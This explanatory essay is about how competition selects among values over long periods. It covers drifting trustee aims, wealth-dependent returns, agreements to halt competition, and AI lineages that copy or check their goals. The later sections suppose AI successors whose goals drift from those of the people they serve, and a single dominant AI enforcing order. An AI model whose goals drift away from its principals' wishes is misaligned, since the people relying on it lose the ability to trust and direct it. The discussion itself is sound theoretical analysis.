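An organisation has to replace its staff every few decades, and the new staff may not share the founder's aims. If a fund's trustees change every ten years and each new group has a 95% chance of keeping the founder's saving rule, the rule has only a 21% chance of lasting 300 years. Across many such funds, this drift reduces the wealth under the original rule by 0.5% a year, enough to cancel a half-point advantage in growth. A charter that forbids any change would help preserve the rule, but it could also stop trustees from selling a failing investment.

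Inheritance has a similar effect on family fortunes when heirs differ in patience, and newcomers without capital can keep less patient savers in business.

### Returns that rise with wealth

A patient saver can also lose to a rival who earns a higher return. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, model households that have the same preferences and differ only in starting wealth. Each household divides its time between working for a wage and managing its capital, and it earns a higher return when it spends more time on management.

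A good plan for investing one million dollars can also work for the next million, so managing investments is worth more to the rich. If doing it full-time adds five percentage points to the annual return, someone with $1 billion gains $50 million a year, while someone with $10,000 gains only $500 and would earn more at a job.

Rich households therefore earn higher returns and keep saving until the return on well-managed capital falls to the discount rate shared by everyone. Poorer households then earn less than their discount rate, so they run down their savings. A small minority ends up with all the capital, although its members are no more patient than anyone else. By the same reasoning, a poor household that earned half a percentage point less than a rich one would need a discount rate half a point lower to keep up.

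Making management less valuable can increase long-run inequality. If management adds only half a percentage point to the return, a household must be much richer before managing its capital full time is worthwhile. The only households that still own capital in the long run are therefore richer than they would be if management added more. An equal distribution of wealth can last in some versions of the model, but the arrival of even a few rich households upsets it.

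Some evidence supports the model's main assumption. A Norwegian study found that richer households earn higher returns even within the same class of asset. But a Swedish study found that richer households' higher returns were largely a reward for taking more risk, so management may explain only part of the difference.

### Ending the competition on purpose

People could also try to stop selection deliberately. Hanson thinks most people who claim to take a long view assume that someone can control competition, an assumption he considers completely wrong. As a partial counterexample, a reader of *Long Views Are Competitive* noted that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have discouraged wars of conquest since 1945, so states with weak economies and institutions survive where stronger rivals might once have absorbed them.

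An agreement could go further and fix everyone's share of resources, with those who gained the most compensating the rest. It would have to include everybody, because even a tiny group left outside could eventually overtake the members if it grew faster.

A world government or a single dominant AI could enforce such an agreement, but its own departments or subsystems might still compete, and those that were good at winning resources could grow at the expense of the others. If it suppressed all internal rivalry, it might stagnate and eventually collapse. It would also struggle to govern colonists who left at close to the speed of light.

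### Whether exact copying would separate values from competition

Selection among values could also end without an authority to stop it, if agents' values stopped changing. Some people expect this to happen once AI systems can pass their values on exactly. Each system could then copy the winning strategy while keeping its own values. Competition would no longer favor some values over others, and their influence on the future would depend on how much power their holders had at the start.

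The main objection is that an AI with a fixed aim has to spend resources checking that every successor shares it, which an AI that doesn't mind what its successors want can avoid. Countries whose colonies broke away are a loose parallel. Some of those colonies became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture even though it had lost control of them.

Whether checks against drift help spread a lineage's original values depends partly on how much they slow its growth. Suppose a lineage of AI systems that makes no checks grows by 20% a year, while 5% of it drifts away from the original values each year. The part that keeps those values grows by about 15%. With quick checks, the lineage grows by 19% and only 1% drifts, so the part with the original values grows by about 18%. With thorough checks, nothing drifts, but growth is only 14%. Quick checks therefore spread the original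 values fastest, but the lineage with no checks grows fastest as a whole and ends up with most of the resources, divided among descendants with many different goals.

If thorough checks reduced annual growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the careful lineage's resources would take about 700 years to halve relative to the careless one's, and the competition might be over by then.

Those who expect decoupling have reasons to think that checks could require few resources. AI systems need not die of old age, and they might be able to inspect each other's minds. Designers might also store a system's goal separately from its knowledge, so that it could learn without changing its goal. But developers do not build today's most powerful AI systems this way. Even if they did, a goal defined in terms of one picture of the world could change in meaning when that picture changed.

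Exact copying also preserves only an AI's current mind. To stay competitive, the AI may have to redesign itself many times, and it would have to predict how a more capable successor would behave. It could refuse to change, but then it might lose to others that took the risk. Copies sent to different places would also have different experiences.

Another argument for decoupling is that competition should eliminate agents without stable goals because they waste resources, for example by spending them to undo their own earlier choices. This doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that consistently wants its successors to have power and doesn't mind what they do with it. AIs of any ability could in principle have any goal, but this gives decoupling little support because some goals may be much harder to preserve through repeated redesign.

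If values continue to affect how well an AI competes, people would take a risk by relying on one to compete on their behalf for a long time and then carry out their wishes, because its successors might stop caring about those wishes. The same pressure would work against an AI that wanted only paper clips, since it too would have to keep its goal from changing.

Even under continued competition, the values that survive could depend on what people did at the start. Much of an agent's environment consists of other agents, so several mixtures of values could be stable. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still carry many accidental features of their distant ancestors.
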